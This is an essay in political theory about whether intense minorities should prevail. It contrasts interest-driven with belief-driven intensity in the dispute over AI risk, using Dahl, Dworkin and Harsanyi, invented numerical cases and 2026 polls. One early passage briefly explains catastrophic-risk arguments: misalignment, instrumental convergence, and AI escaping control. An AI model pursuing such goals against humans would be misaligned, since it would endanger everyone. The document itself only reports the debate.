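# Belief-driven and interest-driven intensity in the politics of AI risk

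## Intense minorities and the dispute over AI risk

A ballot records which policy a person favours but not how much she cares which one wins. Political theorists call this degree of caring intensity, and the intensity problem is whether a minority that cares a great deal should prevail over a majority that cares little. The most familiar intense minorities are people whose own lives a decision would upend, such as residents in the path of a motorway. The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) has added another kind, people who care intensely because they believe that advanced AI may kill everyone. Their opponents think this belief is false, and an argument for deferring to the residents does not obviously extend to people who hold it.

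Suppose two people attend a rally for a pause on developing AI systems more capable than today's best. One is an illustrator who has lost half her income because publishers who used to commission her now generate their pictures with AI. The other is a parent with a secure job and no money in the industry, who thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill his children before they grow old. Both give up their weekends to the campaign and would trade every other issue on the ballot for this one. Most of their fellow citizens would mildly prefer that development continue. If those citizens ought to give way to the illustrator because she cares so much more than they do, should they also give way to the parent?

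The illustrator's intensity is interest-driven because it comes from an unusually large effect on her own life, on facts that both sides accept. Her opponents can see the loss in her invoices, and though they may think it is worth accepting, they do not deny that she bears it. The parent's intensity is belief-driven. If he is right, his opponents stand to lose exactly what he does, and if he is wrong, going ahead does him no unusual harm. His intensity comes from a factual belief that his opponents do not share.

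The pair is invented, but such alliances exist. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a magazine report from autumn 2026, describes a movement that includes scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for an American walkout on 20 October 2026, lists partners including a nurses' union, several climate groups and an organisation called Stop the AI Race. The page also quotes someone who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent.

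### The two camps

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. The fear concerns superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human reasoning, and it rests on two ideas, neither of which assumes that the system is hostile to people. New Humanist, a British magazine, explained both in a Winter 2025 article on the debate. The first is misalignment, which means that the system's goals may differ from ours. The second is instrumental convergence, which means that more resources and fewer obstacles would help the system whatever its goal, and humans could be both a resource and an obstacle.

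Some of the people who warn about AI risk helped build the field. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10 per cent unless governments regulate it strongly. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the world may not have decades to respond, as it did with climate change. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage but holds that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. The typical expert is less alarmed. In a 2023 survey that New Humanist cites, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century was 5 per cent, assuming that someone builds superintelligence.

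On the other side, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rated the danger below that of an asteroid strike, which puts it well under 1 per cent. His estimate and Yudkowsky's therefore differ by a factor of at least a hundred. Other critics object mainly to the attention such estimates get, which they say distracts people from the job losses and environmental damage AI is already causing. Some people also doubt that the alarm is spontaneous. Eastman (2026) covered protests in San Francisco and elsewhere for a conservative American site in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, and put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

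Proposed policies range from a halt in development to no new rules. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a formal moratorium on advanced systems. A milder option is licensing, which would require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing their most capable models. With outside audits, developers could go ahead, but independent inspectors would test their models. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, writing in *Science*, asked for expert agencies with the power to act fast against the few most powerful systems. The American senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), wants to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and a testing regime are in place. On the other side, the investor Peter Thiel has warned that regulation born of fear could do more harm than good, and many technology companies have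 lobbied against new rules of any kind. Thiel has money in AI companies, as New Humanist points out, but Amodei runs one and still warns about AI's dangers, so a person's financial interests don't reliably predict which side they take.

### Dahl's statement of the problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the intensity problem its standard form in 1956, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*. Dahl started from a simple model of democracy in which government should adopt the policy that the members most prefer and give each member's preference equal value. From these two goals Dahl derived what the book calls the Rule: of two alternatives, choose the one that the greater number prefers. In *Polyarchal Democracy*, an excerpt from the book's third chapter, Dahl admitted that what the members "most prefer" could depend on how strongly they prefer it, which weakens the derivation. But trying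 to take strength into account leads to "so deep a morass of obstacles to observation and comparison" that it becomes nearly impossible to say whether a government has met the goal. Leaving strength out means going back to counting how many people prefer each alternative.

The fourth chapter takes up the case in which counting heads looks worst. A bare majority slightly prefers policy x, and a bare minority very strongly prefers policy y. Someone who accepts the Rule when both sides care about equally might find it intolerable here, Dahl wrote, in a passage that Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, reproduce, and "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation." With invented numbers, and with the pause as policy y, the case looks like this:

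| Group | Members | Favours | Strength of each member's preference (0 to 10) | Members × strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm majority | 51 | x: development continues | 1 | 51 |
| Intense minority | 49 | y: a pause | 9 | 441 |

By headcount x wins by two votes, but in the last column y wins by a factor of more than eight. A minority that makes up a share *m* of the voters wins in the last column when its members care, on average, more than (1 − *m*)/*m* times as much as the majority's members. That ratio is barely above 1 for a minority of 49 per cent, 9 for a minority of 10 per cent, and 99 for a minority of 1 per cent. An illustrator who loses income will rarely care 99 times as much as someone with a mild preference, but a person who expects everyone to die can care that much without exaggerating his beliefs. If sums of this kind settled policy, a very small group with a sufficiently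 terrible belief could therefore outweigh everyone else.

The political theorist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, asked in 1960 whether it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm half plus one to overrule a passionate half minus one, and granted that "in such artificial terms the answer is yes." By Kendall and Carey's account, Mayo did not justify this answer, and added only that the situation would not arise, except perhaps for permanent or alienated minorities. Kendall and Carey also criticized Dahl, who in their reading gave no ethical reason for abandoning the Rule in the hard case and appealed to stability instead. The philosopher Morgan, reviewing Dahl's book in 1957, likewise complained that Dahl would not address the ethics, and found his perplexity over how anyone could judge intensity "peculiar". The complaint about ethics seems fair. Most readers of the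 example feel that the minority has a claim, but the example gives no basis for it, and the reasons later writers have supplied (fairness, total welfare, social peace) do not all apply to the same people.

Dahl doubted that any constitution could solve the problem. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez 2020) gives three reasons for his doubt: intensities are hard to observe, it is hard to decide which cases involve the problem, and the framers of the American constitutional rules had other aims. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a weaker source because it is a summary by graduate students, adds that he thought neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate protected intense minorities, though both are often credited with doing so. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, whether or not they are the ones who feel strongly.

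Dahl argues that mostly social conditions protect minorities. Without certain social conditions, no constitutional design will prevent tyranny. Where they hold, policy comes out of constant bargaining among organised groups while most citizens give it little attention, an arrangement Dahl called "minorities rule". *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982) notes that Dahl said three times that the American system gives any active and legitimate group a high probability of making itself heard at some stage of a decision. People who care strongly therefore have a good deal of influence, since they are the ones who organise, but a hearing is less than the right to prevail that the table seemed to suggest.

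Economists have since tried to build the missing rule. Casella and Sanchez tested two schemes, storable votes and quadratic voting, on 647 Californians. Both let a voter concentrate votes on the questions that matter most to her, though quadratic voting charges more for each additional vote on a question. On the four ballot propositions in the test, both schemes produced the same winners as an ordinary majority vote. When the researchers resampled their data 10,000 times for each scheme, a minority won at least one proposition in roughly a third of the runs. Average welfare was somewhat higher than under majority voting, but the improvement was not statistically significant. They measured welfare by asking people how important each issue was to them. An illustrator and a parent could both answer "extremely", and either scheme would treat the two answers alike.

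### Wants and judgements

Whether it ought to treat them alike depends on a distinction that Dahl's x and y leave out. Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding over coffee how to spend the evening. Three of the four have mild preferences. Mr Smith is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, cannot face bridge or the cinema, and badly wants to sit and talk. Kendall and Carey report that some theorists think Smith should clearly have his way, because it means a great deal to him and next to nothing to the others. Smith's preference is a want, so although he could be lying about it, if he is sincere there is nothing further for him to be wrong about. The others need to know how strongly he feels in order to treat him decently.

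Suppose the Joneses are now about to drive home. Mr Jones is certain that snow has closed the road over the hill, and Mrs Jones thinks it is open. They both want to get home, so their wants do not conflict. Mr Jones has made a judgement, a view about what is true or best for all, which can be mistaken. His certainty is not evidence that the road is closed. If he heard the news on the radio, his wife should listen to him because of the report, but if he is only certain, she has no reason to take the long way round. John Rawls wrote that a compelling desire does not show that satisfying it is right "any more than the strength of a conviction argues for its truth," a sentence used as an epigraph to *Preferences*, a collection of philosophical essays. His point counts against desires too, so it would not help the illustrator if she could say only that she minds very much, but she can also point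 to what she has lost.

The parent at the rally wants his children to live, as does nearly everyone who opposes him. They disagree about what AI will do. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson, which Kendall and Carey quote, James Madison imagined a society whose citizens all had precisely the same interests. Decisions there could depend only on "mere opinion concerning the good of the whole", he wrote, and the voice of the majority would be the safest guide to that good. Madison thought such a society a fiction and used it to mock the advocates of simple democracy. Extinction comes closer to the fiction than most political questions do, since it would spare nobody, and by Madison's reasoning an ordinary majority vote would then settle the parent's case. The philosopher Peter Jones has since argued more directly that strong beliefs earn no extra weight in a vote.

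Even if extinction would be the same for everyone, interests in AI differ, because an investor or a patient waiting for a cure has more to gain from continued development than the parent does. The illustrator also relies on a judgement. Her loss is plain, but she assumes that a pause would help her. Her opponents could accept her evidence of that loss and still dispute the assumption, since a halt to new frontier systems would leave the image generators that replaced her work running.

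### Late 2026

For most of its history, the fear of AI catastrophe drew no crowds. A Winter 2025 article in New Humanist found only a few small pavement protests and called AI safety activism "almost monastic". A year later, protests drew modest crowds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported about 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a march through London on 5 December. Extinction Rebellion helped organise the march, which also opposed the spread of data centres. These figures come from one small news site, but nothing suggests a mass movement.

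Worry about AI is common. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of the Americans questioned were concerned about a threat to human survival. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, describes the week in September when a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company publicly put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. The essay suggests that people read the news and within the hour asked a chatbot to draft an email. Kendall and Carey would have expected this, since they thought it highly doubtful that asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly" measures intensity in any sense that matters to a political system. Respondents give up nothing by ticking "very concerned".

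Others share the campaigners' fear of AI, but few will do as much about it or ask for as much. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that the public wants to slow AI development but not to stop it. The campaigners also face another intense minority, which has a great deal of money at stake. In 2024 California's legislature took up a bill to make large AI firms guard against catastrophic harm. Four in five Americans supported it, by New Humanist's account, and lobbying by industry groups and companies including OpenAI helped to defeat it. The companies that fought the bill had obvious interests. The parent also wants to prevail over a lukewarm majority, but his case rests on a prediction that many in that majority do not believe.

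## How to tell the two kinds of intensity apart

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, separates a preference into how likely a person thinks each outcome is and how good or bad she would find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field as being as much a theory of beliefs and desires as a theory of choice. This separation makes it possible to work out how much of the parent's intensity depends on his prediction and how much on what he cares about.

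### Intensity as a sum

Call the pause x and continued development y, the other way round from Dahl's letters. A person's intensity is then:

|Σ p(s)[u(x,s) − u(y,s)]|

Each state s is a way the world might be that determines what each policy would lead to. The person gives each state a probability, p(s), and these probabilities add up to 1. Her utility u(x,s) measures how good she would find the outcome of a pause in that state, and u(y,s) does the same for continued development. The bracket is the advantage of a pause in one state. Σ means that we add up these advantages, each multiplied by the probability of its state. She favours the pause if the total is positive and development if it is negative. The vertical bars remove the plus or minus sign, which leaves how much she cares.

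"Catastrophe" is a poor choice of state because a pause might change whether it happens. "Development would end in catastrophe and a pause would prevent it" is better because its truth doesn't depend on which policy wins. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* presents another solution, Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, which lets the probabilities of the states depend on which policy is chosen. Both methods give the same totals in the example below.

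Economists usually estimate utilities from the risks a person will take. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) imagined a man who pays $5 for one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but the man must care at least 1,000 times as much about winning it as about losing his $5, perhaps because he needs a deposit on a car. Comparing his utilities with someone else's takes a further assumption. Harsanyi thought that we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in the other person's position, with her tastes and upbringing, and conceded that no observation could confirm the result. Philosophers also dispute whether utilities measure well-being, and *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017) defends Harsanyi on that point. Utilities don't have to measure well-being to measure intensity, since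 a person can care a great deal about something that makes her own life no better.

### The illustrator, the parent and the neighbour

Suppose the pause also covers new image generators, and both sides agree that it would save the illustrator commissions worth 30 units. She has no opinion about catastrophe and leaves it out of her calculation. A pause is then 30 units better for her in every state, so her total is 30 whatever probabilities she uses.

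The parent thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone, but he judges a pause by how much it would lower that risk. He thinks it would lower it by 4 percentage points, say from 55 per cent to 51. He counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units and expects a pause to lose him 10 units of benefits, such as delayed medicines. His neighbour assigns the same utilities to the catastrophe and the medicines, but she thinks a pause would lower the risk by only half a percentage point.

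| Person | Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Value of the cut | Certain effect of a pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | left out | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Parent | 4 points | 0.04 × 1,000 = +40 | −10 | +30 |
| Neighbour | half a point | 0.005 × 1,000 = +5 | −10 | −5 |

The parent gives a probability of 0.04 to the state of the world in which a pause averts catastrophe, where pausing is 990 units better than development. He gives 0.96 to all other states, where pausing is 10 units worse. Multiplying each difference by its probability gives 39.6 and −9.6, so the expected advantage of pausing is again 30 units.

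The illustrator and the parent care equally. The parent and the neighbour want the same things to the same degree, and given their utilities, a pause is worth having if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. They are on opposite sides because they disagree about whether it does.

The same 30 can also come from different utilities. A man who accepts the neighbour's half point but thinks the loss is eight times as bad as she does would get 0.005 × 8,000 − 10 = 30. He and the parent would cast the same vote and give up the same number of weekends, even though they disagree about both the danger and how bad it is.

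People with opposed values can even want the same thing because their beliefs also conflict. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to being killed, so each will fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above five in six. They cannot both be right. Such agreement, in which conflicting beliefs and conflicting values happen to cancel out, is called spurious unanimity, and Gilboa and his co-authors deny that it gives society a reason to favour the duel.

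Psychologists likewise separate how much someone cares from why. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, defines the importance of an attitude as a person's interest in it or concern about it, and treats the attitude's links to her values, needs and goals as one possible cause. In 1980, interviewers for the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that government policy stay close, or come closer, to their own position. An answer of 90 could come from almost any mix of probabilities and utilities.

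### The counterfactual test

Suppose a person adopted her opponents' probabilities but kept her own utilities. If she would still feel strongly and be on the same side, disputed beliefs do not explain her intensity. The illustrator's total stays at 30, while the parent's falls from 30 to −5, so he would become a mild opponent of the pause. The test includes the side because a person whose total went from 30 to −30 would care as much as before but would oppose what she used to support.

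Harsanyi had proposed a similar exercise for a different purpose. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which may rest on mistakes, from her true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A, which we can say because a doctor knows which medicine is better. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a pause would do, so nobody can say whether the parent's preference is mistaken in Harsanyi's sense. The counterfactual test needs only the opponents' beliefs, which may themselves be wrong. It also works in reverse, since the neighbour would favour a pause by 30 with the parent's 4 points.

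Intensity is often partly belief-driven and partly interest-driven. If the illustrator came to share the parent's fears and his view of the costs, her total would be 30 + 40 − 10, or 60. With the neighbour's probabilities it would be 25, so a little under half of her intensity would be interest-driven.

If a man objects to a data centre because its noise keeps him awake, his intensity is clearly interest-driven. The developer may think the centre's benefits justify the noise, but can measure it as well as he can. If he also blames the centre for an illness, and the developer's doctors deny the connection, that part of his intensity is belief-driven.

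Interest-driven intensity can favour development too. A shareholder in an AI laboratory, for example, might oppose a pause because it would halve the market value of his shares. People who think AI harmless and people who think it deadly can agree about that loss, because he could have sold at the old price the day before. But if he cares so much because he expects the shares to rise tenfold, his intensity depends largely on a forecast that someone who thinks the market is in a bubble would reject.

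A worker who fears automation is the hardest of these cases to classify by instinct. Suppose a translator would be 100 units worse off if she lost her job, and she thinks a pause would make this 30 percentage points less likely. Her total intensity is then 30. The economists her opponents trust think the difference would be 3 points, which would make her total 3. Nine-tenths of her intensity therefore depends on a disputed forecast, even though she is worried only about her own livelihood and most people would call that self-interest. Her actual stake, meaning what the decision will do to her, also depends on whether she or the economists are right.

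A person can be afraid of AI without feeling strongly about AI policy. Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker, Jack, who would much rather quit but can seldom resist a cigarette. His craving may feel stronger than his wish to quit, but he still prefers to quit. Similarly, a woman who lies awake after watching a film about AI might accept the neighbour's half point when she thinks it over and vote for development, with only a mild preference despite her strong dread. If she lies awake because she believes the film, accepting the neighbour's probabilities would remove most of her dread, and any intensity the dread produces is belief-driven. But some fears don't respond to beliefs, as when people who know that flying is safe still panic at take-off. If her fear is like that and a pause would let her sleep, her opponents can accept that the pause would do her some good.

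### When the values differ

Longtermism is the view that the interests of the very many people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Consider a longtermist who, like the neighbour, puts the chance of catastrophe at only 2 per cent and thinks a pause would lower it to 1.5 per cent. Because he counts everyone who would never be born, he values the loss at 1,000,000 units, and his total is 4,990. Substituting the neighbour's probabilities for his would not change that total, since they are the same, and his own life is no more at risk than hers. This is value-driven intensity, which comes from the moral weight a person gives to an outcome.

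We can see this by swapping the utilities and keeping the probabilities. If the longtermist used the neighbour's 1,000 units for a catastrophe, his total would be −5, the same as hers. Value-driven intensity still depends partly on belief. His total would reach zero if he thought a pause lowered the risk by only one in 100,000, and some of his opponents may think the reduction is even smaller.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, has shown how much the case for accepting AI risk depends on whom one counts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead* that in some of Bostrom's cases, launching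 immediately comes out best even with a 95 per cent chance of doom.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well. A launch with a risk r of killing everyone gives each of them an expected (1 − r) × 1,000 years, which is more than 40 as long as r is below 96 per cent. Now suppose that extinction would also prevent 100,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today, and that those lives would otherwise happen with or without superintelligence. Launching then gives an expected (1 − r) × 101,000 years and not launching gives 100,040, so the highest acceptable risk falls to just under 1 per cent, even though no probability has changed. Haggstrom finds the restriction to living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but most politics has a similar restriction.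 A contributor to the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* says that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived.

Peter Jones's *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) separates judgements from wants, and counts both beliefs about whether a policy is proper and beliefs about whether it will work as judgements. By this definition, the longtermist and the parent are both making judgements. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a better forecast could end the parent's disagreement with the neighbour, whereas the longtermist and the neighbour already agree on the forecast.

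### How likely and how sure

A strong belief in AI catastrophe can mean thinking it very likely, or being very sure of one's estimate, whatever it is. For example, a person can be certain that a fair coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads. She might give the same odds for a chess match between two strangers, but change her mind as soon as she hears who they are.

The formula uses only the probability, not how sure the person is of it. The parent is sure that a pause would lower the risk by 4 points. Another supporter might think a pause is equally likely to lower it by 8 points or not at all. Her average is also 4 points, so her intensity is also 30. But one convincing report could move her intensity to 70 or to −10, while the parent's would hardly change. The longtermist, whose estimate is only 2 per cent, doesn't fit the usual picture of a fervent believer, yet he may have spent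 years arriving at that figure and be extremely reluctant to revise it. So neither a high estimate nor a firmly held one is, by itself, a sign of belief-driven intensity.

### Personal and external preferences

In a February 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books about race and law-school admissions, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a different distinction. He separated personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about how goods and opportunities go to others. For example, someone who wants her town to build a swimming pool because she swims has a personal preference for it. Her neighbor who never swims has an external preference for the pool if he wants it because he admires athletes, or because he thinks the theatre the town might build instead is immoral.

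Dworkin argued that a government that decides by adding up preferences should count only personal ones. If it also counts the admirers' preferences, each swimmer benefits from both her own wish and someone else's wish on her behalf, which he called double counting. Theatregoers lose because other people think little of them. Dworkin did not think external preferences were bad, and in a reply to letters in The New York Review of Books that July, he wrote that nobody could be a liberal without having some. He argued that a welfare programme is equally just whether the majority's views about what others should get support or oppose it.

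Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, accepts the distinction but not all of Dworkin's reasoning. Calling this "double counting" presupposes that external preferences should not count, which is what Dworkin needed to prove. H. L. A. Hart had objected that leaving them out undercounts the people who hold them. Chang also notes that Dworkin never defined a "good". If getting what one wants for other people is itself a good, every external preference becomes a personal one. Dworkin treated altruistic preferences as external, while Harsanyi counted concern for family and friends as personal, so the parent's wish that his children should grow up could be classified either way.

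If a man fears only for his own life, and not for his children's, his preference is personal by Dworkin's definition, since life is a good. But the personal preferences Dworkin has in mind compete. If a town builds a pool, it cannot afford a theatre, and adding up what people want is a way to decide who gets their wish. The man and his neighbour both want to live, and adding their wishes together doesn't help decide whether to pause AI development. The reason for leaving out external preferences doesn't apply to him either, because he has no view about who deserves what. If others lose out on his account, it is because of what he believes about AI, not because he holds them in contempt.

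In his essay, Dworkin accepted that law schools could select by intelligence because the policy depended on the school's own judgement, "right or wrong", that clever lawyers serve other people better. He did not propose to count how many citizens agreed with that judgement, or how strongly. By the same reasoning, officials would assess a forecast about AI rather than include it in a sum of preferences.

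### Whether the two can be separated

All this assumes that we can tell a person's beliefs from her values. We may not be able to, because the same choice can be mathematically consistent with different combinations of the two. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If a dollar is worth as much to her whether or not he recovers, she must think that he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But she might value money twice as much if he were well and could enjoy it with her, in which case the same indifference implies a chance of about 82 per cent.

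The same difficulty arises with any other set of probabilities p′ that treats no state as impossible. If we replace each utility u(x,s) with [p(s)/p′(s)] × u(x,s), probability times utility is unchanged in every state, and so is every choice. Someone who saw only the parent's votes, donations and free weekends could not distinguish him from the man who accepts the half point and thinks the loss eight times as bad. Economists traditionally avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same to a person in every state, which is an absurd assumption for extinction.

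Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife a related question in which she has no stake. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so her bets on that question reveal what she believes. Say she would put the chance that he had the drug at 60 per cent if he recovered and at 20 per cent if he did not. Given the even chance of getting the drug, these answers imply that she puts his chance of recovery in the trial at 75 per cent, because 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Her estimate of his chance of recovery on the placebo must then be 0.4 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method shows that beliefs and values can be separated in principle, but it is hard to apply to the parent because nobody could collect on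 a bet about human extinction if it happened.

Researchers can also ask people what they expect and what they would want if they expected something else, but the answers may be unreliable because beliefs and values affect each other. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who takes up mathematics because it is useful and comes to love it for its own sake. Similarly, a campaigner may join a movement because she fears extinction and find a few years later that her friends, job and self-respect depend on it. Beliefs can also follow interests, as when a shareholder persuades himself that AI is safe. Dworkin thought that prejudice sometimes tied personal and external preferences together so tightly that no practical test could separate them.

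These examples make the test harder to apply, but they do not all count against it. Owning the shares may be the only reason the shareholder believes AI is safe, but he does believe it, and we can still ask what he would want if he did not. The campaigner is a harder case. If she lost her belief, she might also lose much of her concern for future generations, so she could not really adopt her opponents' probabilities and keep her own utilities. The test can sort her present reasons, but it poorly predicts what she would do if she changed her mind. For some people the sorting will have no definite result, but that is no reason to doubt the easy cases, such as the tired Mr Smith in Kendall and Carey, whose wish does not depend on any disputed fact.

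The two kinds of intensity are also easier to tell apart in the AI dispute than in most others, because so many of those involved publish their probabilities. But they usually publish the chance of catastrophe, and the calculation depends on how much a policy would reduce that chance. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90 per cent likely and that no policy would change this has, on that ground, no reason to care whether there is a pause.

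## What drives concern about AI among the public and campaigners

Pollsters ask people how worried they are about AI but rarely ask what they think a policy would change, so nobody can calculate a respondent's intensity the way we can for the invented parent. The American polls from autumn 2026 can still show how many people worry, roughly how strongly, and whether they worry for themselves or for others.

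### How many worry, and how much

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of adults published on 30 September, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival. Of all respondents, 38 per cent were "very" concerned and 35 per cent were "somewhat" concerned, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly call herself somewhat concerned. Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with stricter wording, run with The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33 per cent saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Even this answer is hard to interpret, since a person who puts the chance at 2 per cent might well call that high when the outcome is everyone's death.

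Wording matters just as much in questions about policy. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent chose to slow down and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. A year earlier, a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised a well-known open letter calling for a pause, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters also favoured slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have endorsed both. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but others were probably agreeing with whatever sounded careful. The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, used mostly forced choices in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred required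 safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

Most Americans in late 2026 would rather AI development slowed down, unlike the citizens at the imaginary rally, most of whom mildly preferred that it continue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished a few days earlier, 55 per cent thought slowing AI would be good, 13 per cent thought it would be bad, and about a third took neither side (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). Strong feelings are also mostly on the worried side. In the ABC poll, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good. An American parent who wanted a full stop would still be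 in a minority, but if he would settle for a slowdown, he could outvote his fellow citizens without being given extra weight for the intensity of his views.

AI did not dominate the November midterm elections, however. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI. PBS News reports that the poll surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, a Gallup report from the week before the election, reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. In an AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs came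 well ahead of AI.

The data centres that AI runs on had more effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), based on exit polls, reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a new one in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. For most of them, this opposition was not strong enough to outweigh their other reasons for voting Republican.

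Even fewer people have done anything beyond voting. If 38 per cent of American adults are very concerned about human survival, that is about 100 million people, and hardly any of them have joined a protest.

### Worry for oneself and worry for others

The polls asked about everyday worries as well as extinction. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults covered jobs (GovTech, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*) and local data centres (Texas Scorecard, *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*). A Reuters/Ipsos survey completed on 9 June asked about people's own households (Europe Sun, *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*). A later six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters ended on 5 October, and Taiwan's Yam News reported its results in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅* (2026).

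| Worry | Share | Who would bear the harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make my own job obsolete | 30% | the respondent | GovTech |
| AI could put my household's employment at risk | 53% | the respondent's household | Europe Sun |
| Opposed to a data centre in my community | 65% | the respondent and neighbours | Texas Scorecard |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in general | 70% | mostly other people | GovTech |
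| AI is a threat to American workers | 84% | mostly other people | Yam News |
| AI may escape control and endanger humanity | 62% | everyone | Yam News |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | everyone | ABC News |

More than twice as many people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall as feared for their own. Similarly, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) that Americans' votes depended more on how they thought the country was doing than on their own finances. Unlike the illustrator, a woman with a safe job who dreads mass unemployment is worried about other people's losses, and her worry rests on a forecast that many economists would dispute. Even the 30 per cent who feared for their own jobs (up from 21 per cent a year earlier) were mostly making a forecast, like the translator whose intensity was nine-tenths belief-driven.

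Opposition to local data centres comes closest in these polls to interest-driven intensity. People who opposed one in Quinnipiac's March poll gave electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent) as reasons, and in the ABC poll more people opposed data centres in their own communities than in the country as a whole. A resident can show that her electricity bill has gone up, as the illustrator can show that her invoices have shrunk, but it is harder to show how much of the increase the data centre caused. Party affiliation also seems to matter. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans wanted limits on building data centres.

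The ABC poll also asked whether AI was good or bad for people personally, and the answers split almost evenly, 50 per cent to 49. The 15 per cent who called it "extremely bad" for them may include both people whose work AI threatens, such as illustrators, and people who expect AI to kill them, so the answer doesn't show whether interest or belief drives their concern.

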